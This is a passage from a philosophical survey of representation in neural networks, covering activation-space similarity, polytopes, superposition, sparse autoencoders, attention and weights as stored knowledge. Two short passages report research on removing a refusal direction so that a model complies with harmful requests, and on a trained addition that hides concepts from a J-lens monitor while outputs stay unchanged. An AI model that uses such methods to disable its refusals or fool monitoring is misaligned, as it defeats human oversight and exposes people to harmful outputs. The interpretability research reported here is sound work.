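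In 1998, Churchland changed the theory so that a point's content depended on its position relative to the other contentful points in the same space and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The change was inspired by Laakso and Cottrell's method, not published until 2000, which compares the distances between points instead of their coordinates. The table illustrates the method with three colour samples. Each row gives an invented network's activation vectors for the samples and the distances between them.

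| Network | Red | Yellow | Blue | Red to yellow | Red to blue | Yellow to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Networks A and B have different numbers of units, but every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the two lists of distances have a correlation of 1, a perfect match. Network C has the same three activation vectors as A, but the vectors for red and blue are swapped. The distances in C get shorter where those in A get longer, and the correlation is −1, a perfect mismatch.

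Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gave 196,251 distances between pairs of samples for each network. Shea says the networks were compared by the rank order of these distances, while Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes the comparison as an ordinary correlation. The first experiment varied how the input units coded the colours and kept the hidden layer at three units. Correlations between networks with the same input coding were above 0.9. Networks with different codings were also significantly correlated, except where one of them used a coding with arbitrarily assigned numbers. The correlation between input distances and hidden distances was only about 0.2, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the arrangement of the inputs.

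The second experiment varied the hidden layer from one to ten units. Networks with at least three hidden units, the minimum for satisfactory performance, had correlations of about 0.9. Laakso and Cottrell also trained sets of ten networks with five hidden units each and different starting weights, and found a correlation of 0.93. Townsend repeated all the experiments with similar results.

### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

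Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that a test that rates layers with different numbers of units as similar cannot be measuring similarity of content. They argued that if the dimensions of the space have meanings at all, each extra unit adds a meaning, so such layers cannot share contents, just as "wet and drinkable" does not have the same content as "wet, drinkable and H₂O".

Shea answers that this argument still treats each unit as having its own meaning, an assumption Churchland had given up. Network B supports Shea's answer. Its third unit adds an axis to the activation space, but B's three points still form a triangle of the same shape as A's. The number of units limits the possible arrangements of the points but does not determine which distinctions the network makes.

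Fodor and Lepore also argued that contents cannot be similar unless they could in principle be identical. Shea agrees, but denies that this is a problem. Two networks with the same starting weights and the same training in the same order would have a correlation of exactly 1. Identical contents may be rare in practice, but the theory defines them.

Part of the original worry remains, because distances alone do not determine what any point is about. The correlation between A and C is −1 only because the points are labelled by colour. Without the labels, the two networks have the same triangle. Laakso and Cottrell could compare their networks because all of them had received the same samples, so the connection to the colours came from outside the geometry. Churchland's revised theory allows for this by including causal relations to the environment, but what a point is about then depends in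 large part on those relations. Neuroscientists have run into related problems since *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a similar method for comparing brains with models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trace some of that field's contradictory findings to researchers drawing mistaken conclusions from such comparisons about how the systems work.

Shea and Churchland also disagree about what a high correlation means. Shea holds that relative position helps to identify the clusters but is not part of their content. Two networks could therefore have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements, so a low correlation would not show that their contents differ.

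Townsend's face recognition experiments show that this can happen. Townsend trained 105 small networks, with 5 to 25 hidden units, to identify the ten people in one set of photographs, and another 105 to identify the fifteen people in a second set. The networks correctly identified 91% to 99% of the people in photographs held back from training. With all the photographs included, the average correlations between networks were 0.83 and 0.74. But when Townsend compared only the distances between the average points for each person, the correlation was 0.07 in both sets. The overall correlations were probably high because every network puts photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people further apart.

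If relative position fixes content, these networks have very different representations of the same ten people. Shea's theory gives the more natural result that they share ten contents and arrange them differently. Larger networks, with 80 hidden units, did have similar arrangements, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. Townsend's colour networks also developed consistent arrangements, which match human judgements of colour. So the arrangement may be informative about some tasks and network sizes, but a network doesn't need a particular arrangement to tell people apart.

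### Azhar's polytopes

Clusters have vague edges, and most of activation space lies outside them. Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, published in its final form in 2016, proposes regions with exact boundaries instead. A polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a polygon in the plane. Suppose a network has two hidden units and one output unit that computes

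y = tanh(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3)

and the designer reads a positive y as one class and a negative y as the other. Then the line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0 divides activation space into two polytopes, and every possible activation vector on the same side leads to the same answer. More output units add more lines and divide the space further.

Azhar assigns contents by mutual information, the measure that Harding applies to probes. The contribution of an input class x and a polytope y is

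p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability that an input belongs to class x and lands in polytope y. The polytope represents the class with the largest contribution. Suppose there are five triangles and five circles, all equally likely, and one circle lands on the triangles' side. For the polytope on that side, triangles contribute 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.3), or about 0.37 bits, while circles contribute about −0.16. The polytope represents triangles, and the stray circle is an error.

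Azhar presents this as a new solution to the disjunction problem, which arose with "face or socket". Here the problem is to explain why the polytope doesn't correctly represent "triangle or circle". In the example, that category contributes nothing because it covers every input. But "triangle or that particular circle" contributes 0.6 × log₂(1 / 0.6), or about 0.44 bits, which is more than "triangle" does. The right answer therefore depends on listing the permitted classes in advance, so Azhar's theory needs a restriction much like Shea's exclusion of artificial properties.

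Polytopes have an advantage over clusters because the output weights define them, so they reflect how the network uses its hidden layer. In the red detector, if an output above one half means "red", the line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates the red objects from the white ones. But the four activation vectors form a square and contain no clusters. Shea could reply that the detector is linear and that he considers clusters necessary only in nonlinear networks. Anyone can redescribe a linear network so that single units are enough, in this case by treating h₁ + h₂ as one unit.

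The same feature makes polytopes less useful for explanation. Saying that a new input landed in the polytope for triangles just means that the network called it a triangle. Saying that it landed in a cluster adds that it resembles earlier inputs in the hidden layer. In NETtalk, the polytope method would produce regions for the network's outputs but would not group the vowels together. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* uses "polytope" for a different kind of region, in which each nonlinearity stays in the same state. The paper combines the two ideas by grouping activity into clusters, with the aim of finding small regions that each have a single meaning.

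Both clusters and polytopes become too numerous to be practical when properties combine freely. If each combination of 20 yes-or-no properties had its own cluster, the layer would need over a million clusters. Wiles and Ollila (1992) studied networks that had to record which features occurred together in a visual scene, and found that the networks represented conjunctions by the intersections of neighbouring regions. Similarly, where some clusters are simple sums of others, Shea counts only the basic ones as primitive vehicles. He suggests finding them with principal components analysis, which finds the few directions in which the points vary most. He warns that many sets of directions can fit the same points equally well, so most of the chosen directions should correspond to regions that contain clusters. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory drops that requirement for transformer language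 models and treats the directions themselves as bearers of content.

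## Do language models represent with directions, surfaces or distances?

Researchers who tried to read language models one unit at a time found that many units are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and that many properties leave traces across a large number of units. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on which properties one has in mind. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) built small networks by hand to sort points in a plane into four quadrants. If the relevant properties are the signs of the coordinates x and y, a unit that responds to positive x has one meaning and a unit that responds to positive x + y mixes two. If the same plane is described with axes rotated by 45 degrees, the second unit has one meaning and the first mixes two, even though the weights are the same.

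Directions avoid part of this difficulty because a direction can combine several units. In the red detector, neither unit separated colour from shape, but the direction (1, 1) did. That layer had two units for two properties, but a layer can hold more properties than it has units, which is the stronger reason for studying directions.

### Three properties in two units

Suppose a layer with two units represents whether an object is red, round or shiny. Each property could have its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for round and (−0.5, −0.87) for shiny. The activation vector for an object is the sum of the directions for the properties it has. To read a property, the next layer takes the dot product of this vector and the property's direction, and replaces a negative result with zero.

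| Object | Activation vector | Reading for red | Reading for round | Reading for shiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red and round | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This arrangement is called superposition, and it causes interference between properties. Red alone adds −0.5 to the readings for round and shiny, which does no harm because negative readings become zero. When two properties are present, their readings drop to 0.5, but a later layer that counts any reading above 0.25 as present would still be right. When all three are present, the directions cancel, and the object has the same representation as one with none of the properties. If each property independently occurs in a tenth of objects, this happens once in a thousand objects. If each occurs in half of them, it happens once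 in eight. Superposition therefore works well only when most properties are absent most of the time. It also produces polysemantic units, such as the first unit here, which changes with all three properties.

Large layers have much more room. In a layer with 4,000 units, two directions chosen at random typically meet within about one degree of a right angle, so they barely interfere. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, quote a popular estimate that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 directions at 88 to 92 degrees from one another. This can't be right. Among N directions in d dimensions, some pair must have a cosine whose size is at least

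√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

which here is 0.1, so at least one pair is more than five degrees away from a right angle. Their general point still holds, because the number of directions that fit within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and language models have thousands.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this picture. It holds that networks represent properties as directions in activation space, so that an activation vector h is approximately a sum

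h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₘcₘ

where each c is a fixed direction, each a is zero or positive and gives the strength of one property, and most of the a's are zero for any one input. The number of directions, m, can be far larger than the number of units.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method and do not test it. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which all properties have directions, from a weak version, in which some do. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the property in question.

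Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, property and dataset for each claim, and whether it concerns what a linear probe can read or what the later computation uses. The choice of property can change whether a representation appears linear. Linear probes on Othello-GPT were only 62% to 75% accurate when they classified pieces as black or white, but reached 99% in the fourth layer when they classified them as "mine" or "yours". Results also vary between relations. In the models that Merullo and colleagues studied in 2025, a linear map takes countries to their capitals but fails to take companies to their chief executives, apparently because the training data mentions countries and capitals together more often. The mathematical arguments for linear representations apply to a model's last layer, yet probing and intervention usually work best in the middle layers,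 and this mismatch remains unexplained.

The phrase "the direction for red" is ambiguous. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish the step that activity takes when a property is added from the weights that a reader uses to detect the property. In the red detector, both point along (1, 1). If we double the second hidden unit's activity and halve its weight to the output, the network gives the same outputs as before, but the step for red becomes (1, 2) and the output weights become (½, ¼), which point along (2, 1). The two directions are now 37 degrees apart. The angle between a probe and a step therefore depends on the units of measurement as well as on the computation.

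### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If an activation vector is a sum of directions, the researcher would like to recover the terms without knowing the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two steps. It first computes a long list z of strengths, and then rebuilds the activation vector from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)  
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Training on many activation vectors minimises the average of

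‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is λ times the sum of the strengths, which penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used lists of 73,728 entries for a model whose layers have 2,304 units. Researchers then look at the texts that most activate an entry and try to say what those texts have in common.

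In the three-property layer, the vector (1, 0) can be written as the red direction alone, or as twice the red direction plus the round and shiny directions. Both are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training pushes towards the first.

The penalty can also lead an autoencoder to learn the wrong entries. The vector for a red and round object, (0.5, 0.87), incurs a penalty of 2λ when built from the red and round directions. Because the vector has length 1, an autoencoder with a spare entry could align that entry with it and reduce the penalty to λ. If red and round objects are common, training will tend to produce an entry for "red and round", even though the layer represents the two properties separately. Real autoencoders have related faults. An entry for one property may split into several narrower ones, and in "absorption" a general entry fails to activate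 on some examples of its property because other entries partly represent that property instead.

### Steering and removing directions

Changing activity along a direction often has the effect its label predicts. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One feature they found, a direction in the model's activity, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Such results show that a direction can control the output. Beckmann and Queloz take them to show also that the model uses the feature when it produces its output. But no ordinary text drives the feature to ten times its maximum, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the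 direction does at ordinary strengths.

Removal avoids this problem of dose. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite a study in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations impaired its ability to match verbs to their subjects, which is the kind of specific damage Harding asks for.

Work on refusal combines both methods. Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing activity along it made the model comply with harmful ones. Yao and colleagues point out that the vector's length affects the result of adding it, whereas removal depends only on the line it lies along. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions later studies suggesting that refusal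 and truthfulness each occupy several dimensions. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, because removing activity along one line may be enough to disable a mechanism that uses several dimensions.

### Days on a circle and other curved surfaces

Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. For days, number them from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day k at

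(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The first coordinate alone doesn't identify the day, since Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. The second coordinate is different for every day but puts the days out of order, with Monday (0) between Thursday (0.43) and Friday (−0.43). A straight line in calendar order would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On the circle, moving forward two days is the same rotation whichever day you start from. Engels and colleagues found that models use such circles when they calculate with days and months, which counts against the strong version of the hypothesis.

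Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Numbers used in addition lie on a spiral in several models, and a small recurrent network encodes the positions of items in a sequence in concentric layers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curved arrangements of ages, temperatures, dates and colours in layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model. A manifold here is a low-dimensional curve or surface, although Bhalla and colleagues admit that their use of the term is "partly hope". When they moved activation vectors gradually between the average positions for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is better evidence than a picture of a circle because it shows that position on the surface affects the output.

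The proposal that goes with these results keeps the sum but makes each term a point on some surface. The simplest such surface is a ray from the origin, along which a term can vary only in length. A circle lies in a plane, so someone who allows representations to be planes as well as lines can still call it linear. The remaining disagreement is whether the plane is enough to describe the vehicle or the circle matters too.

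In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric test for how much of a language model is curved in this way. The test uses the directions in which an activation vector can move a little while staying on its surface. A point on a ray from the origin can move only along the ray, so the whole vector lies along the permitted direction. A point on a circle around the origin can move only at right angles to its vector, so no part of the vector lies along the permitted direction. Splitting a vector into the part along its permitted directions and the remainder should therefore separate linear from curved content.

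The split worked almost perfectly in a small network that Mackey and colleagues trained to add modulo 53, which such networks do with circles, and to copy a list of independent strengths. Keeping only the linear part preserved copying and reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder preserved addition and badly damaged copying. In three language models with three to seven billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the linear part, except in tasks already known to involve curves. But Mackey and colleagues measured interpretable content with a linear map from activations to words, which may have favoured linear content. The test also depends on circles being centred near the origin, and they call it a heuristic.

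### Do autoencoders recover the network's own directions?

An autoencoder that has only straight directions can still cover a circle by assigning entries to different stretches of it. Bhalla and colleagues found roughly this with five types of autoencoder. On the curve for years, some entries responded to a decade and others to the final digit, and so became active every ten years. The entries overlapped and duplicated one another, and no small group accounted for the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that autoencoders often differ between training runs because a circle can be divided in many ways, though this is only a possible explanation. The finding could also explain why steering with a single entry, which pushes the activity off the curve, is unreliable.

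The features a sparse autoencoder learns can differ greatly between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights, and only 30% of the features recurred in one autoencoder with 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that even when individual directions did not recur across 96 runs, the region they spanned largely did. These directions also took up fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones.

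More training data helps, but the entries converge much later than reconstruction quality does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared small training runs with one on 500 million tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. For one design, runs on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations well, but only 2% of their entries closely matched those of the large run. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the entries must eventually match if, among other conditions, the training objective has a single best set of directions. That condition fails if a circle can be divided into directions in many equally good ways.

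Curvature can't be the whole explanation, because autoencoders also fail on data with no curves in it. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors, each the sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

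On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. The versions with random parts scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on how well a language model could describe their entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's answers. Such similar scores are a serious problem for the tests, though one of the three versions was not fully random. It let each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8, so the direction could reach a cosine of 0.6 with some other, meaningful direction, compared with about 0.02 for two typical unrelated directions in a space of this size.

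Sparse autoencoders are therefore best used to suggest candidates, which researchers must then test by intervention. Paulo and Belrose call the features an autoencoder finds a useful decomposition of activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. Some critics argue that such decompositions reflect the data passed through the model more than the model itself. These criticisms don't rule out that models use directions, and the evidence for directions from the edits to Othello-GPT and the experiments on singular and plural did not depend on an autoencoder.

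### Attention and the relations between activations

So far every candidate has been a feature of one activation vector at a time. Mallory argues that transformers also represent with relations between vectors, because attention computes with those relations. For each position in a text, an attention head (one of several copies of the mechanism in a layer) multiplies the activation vector x by one weight matrix to get a "query" and by another to get a "key". The score between positions i and j is

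score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of dimensions in a query. The head turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to decide how much information to bring over from each other position.

Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where "it" refers to the class. Suppose an attention head's query for "it" is (1, 2), its key for "student" is (2, 0) and its key for "class" is (1, 2). Ignoring the division by √d and the other words, the scores are 2 for "student" and 5 for "class", so "class" gets about 95% of the attention weight. The link between "it" and "class" depends on both the query and the key, so neither vector alone is a plausible vehicle for that link. Mallory holds that the vehicle is the relation between the two vectors.

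According to Mallory, this sets transformers apart from recurrent networks, which compress all the input so far into one hidden vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. The contrast may be too sharp, since nonlinear layers can approximate a comparison between two parts of a single vector. But attention compares vectors directly, for every permitted pair of positions.

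Every network has distances between its activation vectors, even if nothing depends on them. Mallory therefore separates analogue representation, in which the representing states vary systematically with what they represent, from structural representation, in which some operation also uses the relations among those states. A thermometer is analogue because a higher column means a higher temperature. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, rejects the distinction and treats a map as a thermometer with more dimensions. Mallory replies that a medium can gain dimensions without gaining any operation that is sensitive to them. This seems right for neural networks. In Townsend's small face recognition networks, the arrangement of people in activation space differed between networks and made little difference to success.

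Mallory also concedes to Maley that the match between vehicles and contents need not be one to one. The red detector is an example, because it has two activation vectors for red objects. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether such matches could give a model contents about the world when it has only been given text. That depends on how the model uses the matches and on its connection to the world, so a matrix of scores is not enough to answer the question.

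Attention uses a score that is not quite a distance. A distance is the same in both directions, but the score from "it" to "class" can differ from the score from "class" to "it". Yao and colleagues also point out that the distances can change while every score stays the same. If we double the first number in every query and halve the first number in every key, the query for "it" becomes (2, 2) and the key for "class" becomes (0.5, 2). Their score is still 5, but the distance between them goes from 0 to 1.5. Distances between queries and keys therefore depend partly on how the weights happen to be written down. Mallory's argument still holds if the vehicle is the score rather than the distance.

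One transformer would then contain several kinds of vehicle and several formats, or ways of structuring them. A token's ID number can be purely nominal, so token 500 need not have a meaning between those of tokens 499 and 501. Directions can be analogue, and attention scores can be structural.

### Klein's case for a simpler format

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, draws the more restrictive conclusion that the format of a transformer's internal processing is at most a list. Klein defines a format by the operations it allows and what they leave unchanged. Unlike a set, a list has exactly one order. Graphs and trees have more structure than lists, and Klein assumes that human language processing needs a format of this richer kind.

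Klein's argument concerns the residual stream rather than the weights, because Klein thinks format matters where computation happens. In most models that generate text, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so adding words at the end doesn't change the earlier vectors. Klein suggests that transformers imitate finite automata, simple machines that move between a limited number of states as they read a sequence.

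Evidence that language models are sensitive to grammar does not refute this on its own. Millière and Buckner describe models that make the verb agree with "keys" after "The keys to the cabinet". They also describe models trained only on adjacent subjects and verbs that still get agreement right when many words separate the two. Klein accepts that models represent facts about linguistic structure. A photograph of a family tree also contains facts about who descends from whom, but nobody can move one branch in it and have the other relatives' positions change to match.

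A more promising reply begins with Mallory's scores. Each attention head's scores form a table with an entry for every permitted pair of positions, which is a standard way for a computer to store a graph. The model therefore computes with more structure than a list has. Klein could answer that the table is temporary and that the result returns to a stream with one vector per position. The two philosophers disagree largely because Klein describes what passes between the layers, while Mallory includes what happens inside an attention head. Klein also allows that complex formats can be built from simple ones, so the question is whether trained models build trees and maintain them across layers. An argument from the architecture alone probably can't settle this. Klein archived the paper as an unfinished draft but stood by its general argument.

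### What the next layer can read

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, hold that a representation's vehicle consists of the physical properties a system is sensitive to, and that its format depends on the operations it can undergo. The vehicle of a paper map includes the printed shapes but not the type of paper. Saying that a network represents with directions, surfaces or distances therefore assumes something about the operations later in the network.

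Directions require a weaker assumption than surfaces or distances, namely that the trained weights read along the direction in question. Every unit in the next layer already computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read any direction, and a threshold can remove weak interference.

The circle of days is a more interesting case, because a later layer could use it in different ways. Multiplying the activation vector for one day by the direction for another gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the days are the same and at most 0.62 if they differ. A layer that only needs to name the day can therefore use seven directions and a threshold of, say, 0.8. Its behaviour gives no reason to treat the circle as the vehicle. Moving forward by a fixed number of days uses the circle's shape, but it still takes only one matrix, which rotates every point by the same angle. Adding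 a number of days that varies with the input requires more, since

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

contains products of two changing quantities. A weighted sum can't compute these, so the claim that a model adds days on a circle assumes some nonlinear step that does. Vehicles that are relations between positions also need such products, which attention provides.

Tools that predict what later layers will read can be wrong when a layer's activity normally lies on surfaces. Mackey and colleagues used a linear map, the "J-lens", that averages how small changes to a layer's activity would affect the final layer. These include changes that move the activity off its usual surfaces. When they restricted the map to changes that stay on those surfaces, it performed much worse. They also trained a small addition to a model that erased concepts from the J-lens readout without changing the model's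 outputs. Someone monitoring that model with the J-lens would wrongly conclude that the concepts were absent.

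## Do the weights represent what a network knows?

An activation vector lasts only until the next input replaces it, but a trained network can answer the same question correctly a month later. Something other than activations must account for this, and training changes only the weights, including the constants added at each unit. Connectionists have therefore usually said that the weights encode a network's knowledge, which could mean at least three things.

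| Claim | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network is disposed to answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | It would give this answer if asked | A wrong answer |
| Its weights store the fact | Some lasting part of the network accounts for its answers about where the tower is | No part can change these answers without changing many unrelated ones |
| Its weights represent the fact | The stored part has the fact as its content, could be false, and explains the network's behaviour through that content | An explanation that mentions only the part's effects works just as well |

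A disposition doesn't require storage. For example, a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, but no part of the cube stores that fact.

### A network with sixteen propositions

The best-known argument against separate storage comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They trained a network to classify ten propositions as true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six as false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encoded the animal and the other eight encoded what it has, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They stopped training once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in its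 training set.

The network has only 68 weights and five constants, and many of them contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its representation of a particular proposition on a given occasion. In everyday psychology, we assume that such questions make sense. Suppose a butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, and infers that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both, and we assume there is a fact about which he used.

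They argued that if human memory works like this network, then people have no beliefs in the everyday sense. They left open whether memory does work that way. Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues against inferring from connectionism that everyday psychology is false. Quantum physics fails to vindicate our common-sense view of middle-sized objects, but this doesn't imply that there are no tables or chairs.

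Ramsey and colleagues also argued that a belief could not be the pattern of hidden activity that a proposition produces, because most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials while hardly ever thinking about it, and no pattern of activity lasts that long. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they saw no way to say that the disposition about the hotel played a part in an inference while the one about the train did not.

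To illustrate the point, they trained a second network on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and the differences didn't correspond systematically to the extra proposition. This comparison is weak evidence, because different random starting weights could have produced such differences even without the extra proposition.

### Adding one fact by hand

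Their input codes allow a better test, and its result counts against their argument. The second half of the code begins with 00 in all sixteen original propositions, so the ninth and tenth input units are off for all of them. The code for "have eggs" is 11001000, which turns both units on. In the trained first network, changing only the four weights from the ninth unit, one to each hidden unit, would leave all sixteen original answers exactly the same.

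Four weights are enough to add the new fact. "Fish have fins", which the network already classifies as true, turns on units 13 and 14 as well as the units for fish. "Fish have eggs" turns on 9, 10 and 13. If w₉ⱼ is the weight from input unit 9 to hidden unit j, then setting

w₉ⱼ = w₁₄ⱼ − w₁₀ⱼ

for each hidden unit makes the two propositions have the same effect on the hidden layer. The output for "Fish have eggs" is then above 0.9. The network also classifies "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs" as false, because it now treats eggs exactly as it treats fins. Restoring the four old weights removes the fact again.

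This shows that a network of this design can hold a separately stored fact, but not that the original sixteen propositions are stored separately or that ordinary training would have put the seventeenth in those four weights. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that a hidden separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument. They compared it to a word processor that scatters a sentence across a computer's memory, making it hard to find but still possible to erase without affecting the others. They thought their critics had to show that networks like theirs probably do something similar.

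### Do weights resemble what a network has learned about?

Shea rejected weights as vehicles because they differ too much between networks. O'Brien and Opie (2005) support this premise with data in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* They trained 20 networks to sort colour samples with nearly perfect accuracy, then compared the weights into the hidden layer for all 190 pairs of networks. The correlations were scattered around zero.

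However, this kind of correlation compares weights position by position, so it can miss a resemblance. Swapping the red detector's two hidden units, along with their output weights, doesn't change what the detector does, but the correlation between the old W and the new one is −0.33. For this reason, O'Brien and Opie looked for a less direct similarity.

They had a philosophical reason to want one. In their view, a process is a computation only if the contents of representations shape its course. The step from input to hidden layer produces the hidden activity, and the weights determine that step. If the weights have no content, the network merely associates one pattern with another. Ramsey had argued in 1997 that we gain nothing by calling weights representations, because all of a network's know-how is superimposed on the same weights and no single weight stands for a particular command.

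O'Brien and Opie's answer concerns the "fan-in" of a hidden unit, their term for the list of weights into it, which is one row of W. They trained networks with three hidden units on about 25 samples each of red, green and blue. Each sample was a list of 61 numbers that gave the light reflected at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. In the network they present, each fan-in resembled the average spectrum of a different colour, with larger weights at the wavelengths where that colour reflected more light.

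This resemblance would help explain how the network works. A hidden unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, so the total is high when the inputs and weights have similar shapes. With only three wavelengths, a red sample might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) and a blue one (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). A fan-in of (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) gives 0.86 for the red sample and 0.22 for the blue one, so the unit acts as a template for red.

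But a unit can tell the samples apart without being a template for either. The fan-in (−1, 0, 1) separates them more widely, giving 0.8 for red and −0.8 for blue. It has the shape of the difference between the two spectra and resembles neither one. Nothing in the task favours templates over differences, so the resemblance between a fan-in and a spectrum may depend on the particular network.

O'Brien and Opie's example came from a network with exactly as many hidden units as colours. Townsend trained networks on five colours and varied the number of hidden units. With five hidden units, some fan-ins resembled an average spectrum and others didn't. With two, three, four or 25, there was no clear resemblance, and some fan-ins had erratic shapes that were hard to match to anything in the task. Townsend suggests that the shapes of the spectra may be spread across several fan-ins in complicated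 combinations. That could be right, but it gives up the simple explanation that made the original example attractive. The arrangement of hidden activity was consistent from one of Townsend's networks to another, so the results favour Shea's view that activity explains shared success better than weights do.

### Are weights like a map?

Another defence of O'Brien and Opie, *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (Simms, 2004), compares the weights to a map. It points out that a network produces only one activation vector at a time, so the full arrangement of vectors in activation space never exists all at once. The weights do, which makes them more like a real map, and giving the network an input is like using the map to find out where to go.

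Simms illustrates this with the philosopher Robert Cummins's example of a car that finds its way through a maze. As the car moves, its wheels pull a card past the steering axle, and the shape of the card steers the car. The card is a lasting structure that guides behaviour because it corresponds to the maze.

Simms takes seriously the doubts about whether weights represent what a network knows. The philosopher John Haugeland asked whether a system's abilities are "no more representational than a reflex or an allergy". Ramsey objected that a system follows rules only if different rules can operate at different times, whereas a network applies all its weights to every input. Simms replies that this objection would apply to any map, because nobody can use only one part of a map at a time.

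This reply isn't convincing. Only one part of Cummins's card touches the axle at any moment, and a driver who stays on the highways uses only that part of a road map. Someone can also correct one street on a map and leave the rest alone. A better reply is that networks don't use all their weights every time, since a weight that multiplies zero contributes nothing. In the animal network, input units 7 and 8 are on only for propositions about dogs, so the weights from those units have no effect when the network processes propositions about cats or fish.

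Haugeland suggested that weights might represent what stays constant across different views of a thing. No two views of a friend's face are exactly alike, but all are views of the same thing, which no single view contains. Weights that let a network recognise the face from any angle could represent that thing. Simms accepts that weights may be representations in this sense, but doubts that they could do everything representations do, such as combine easily in inference.

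### Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge

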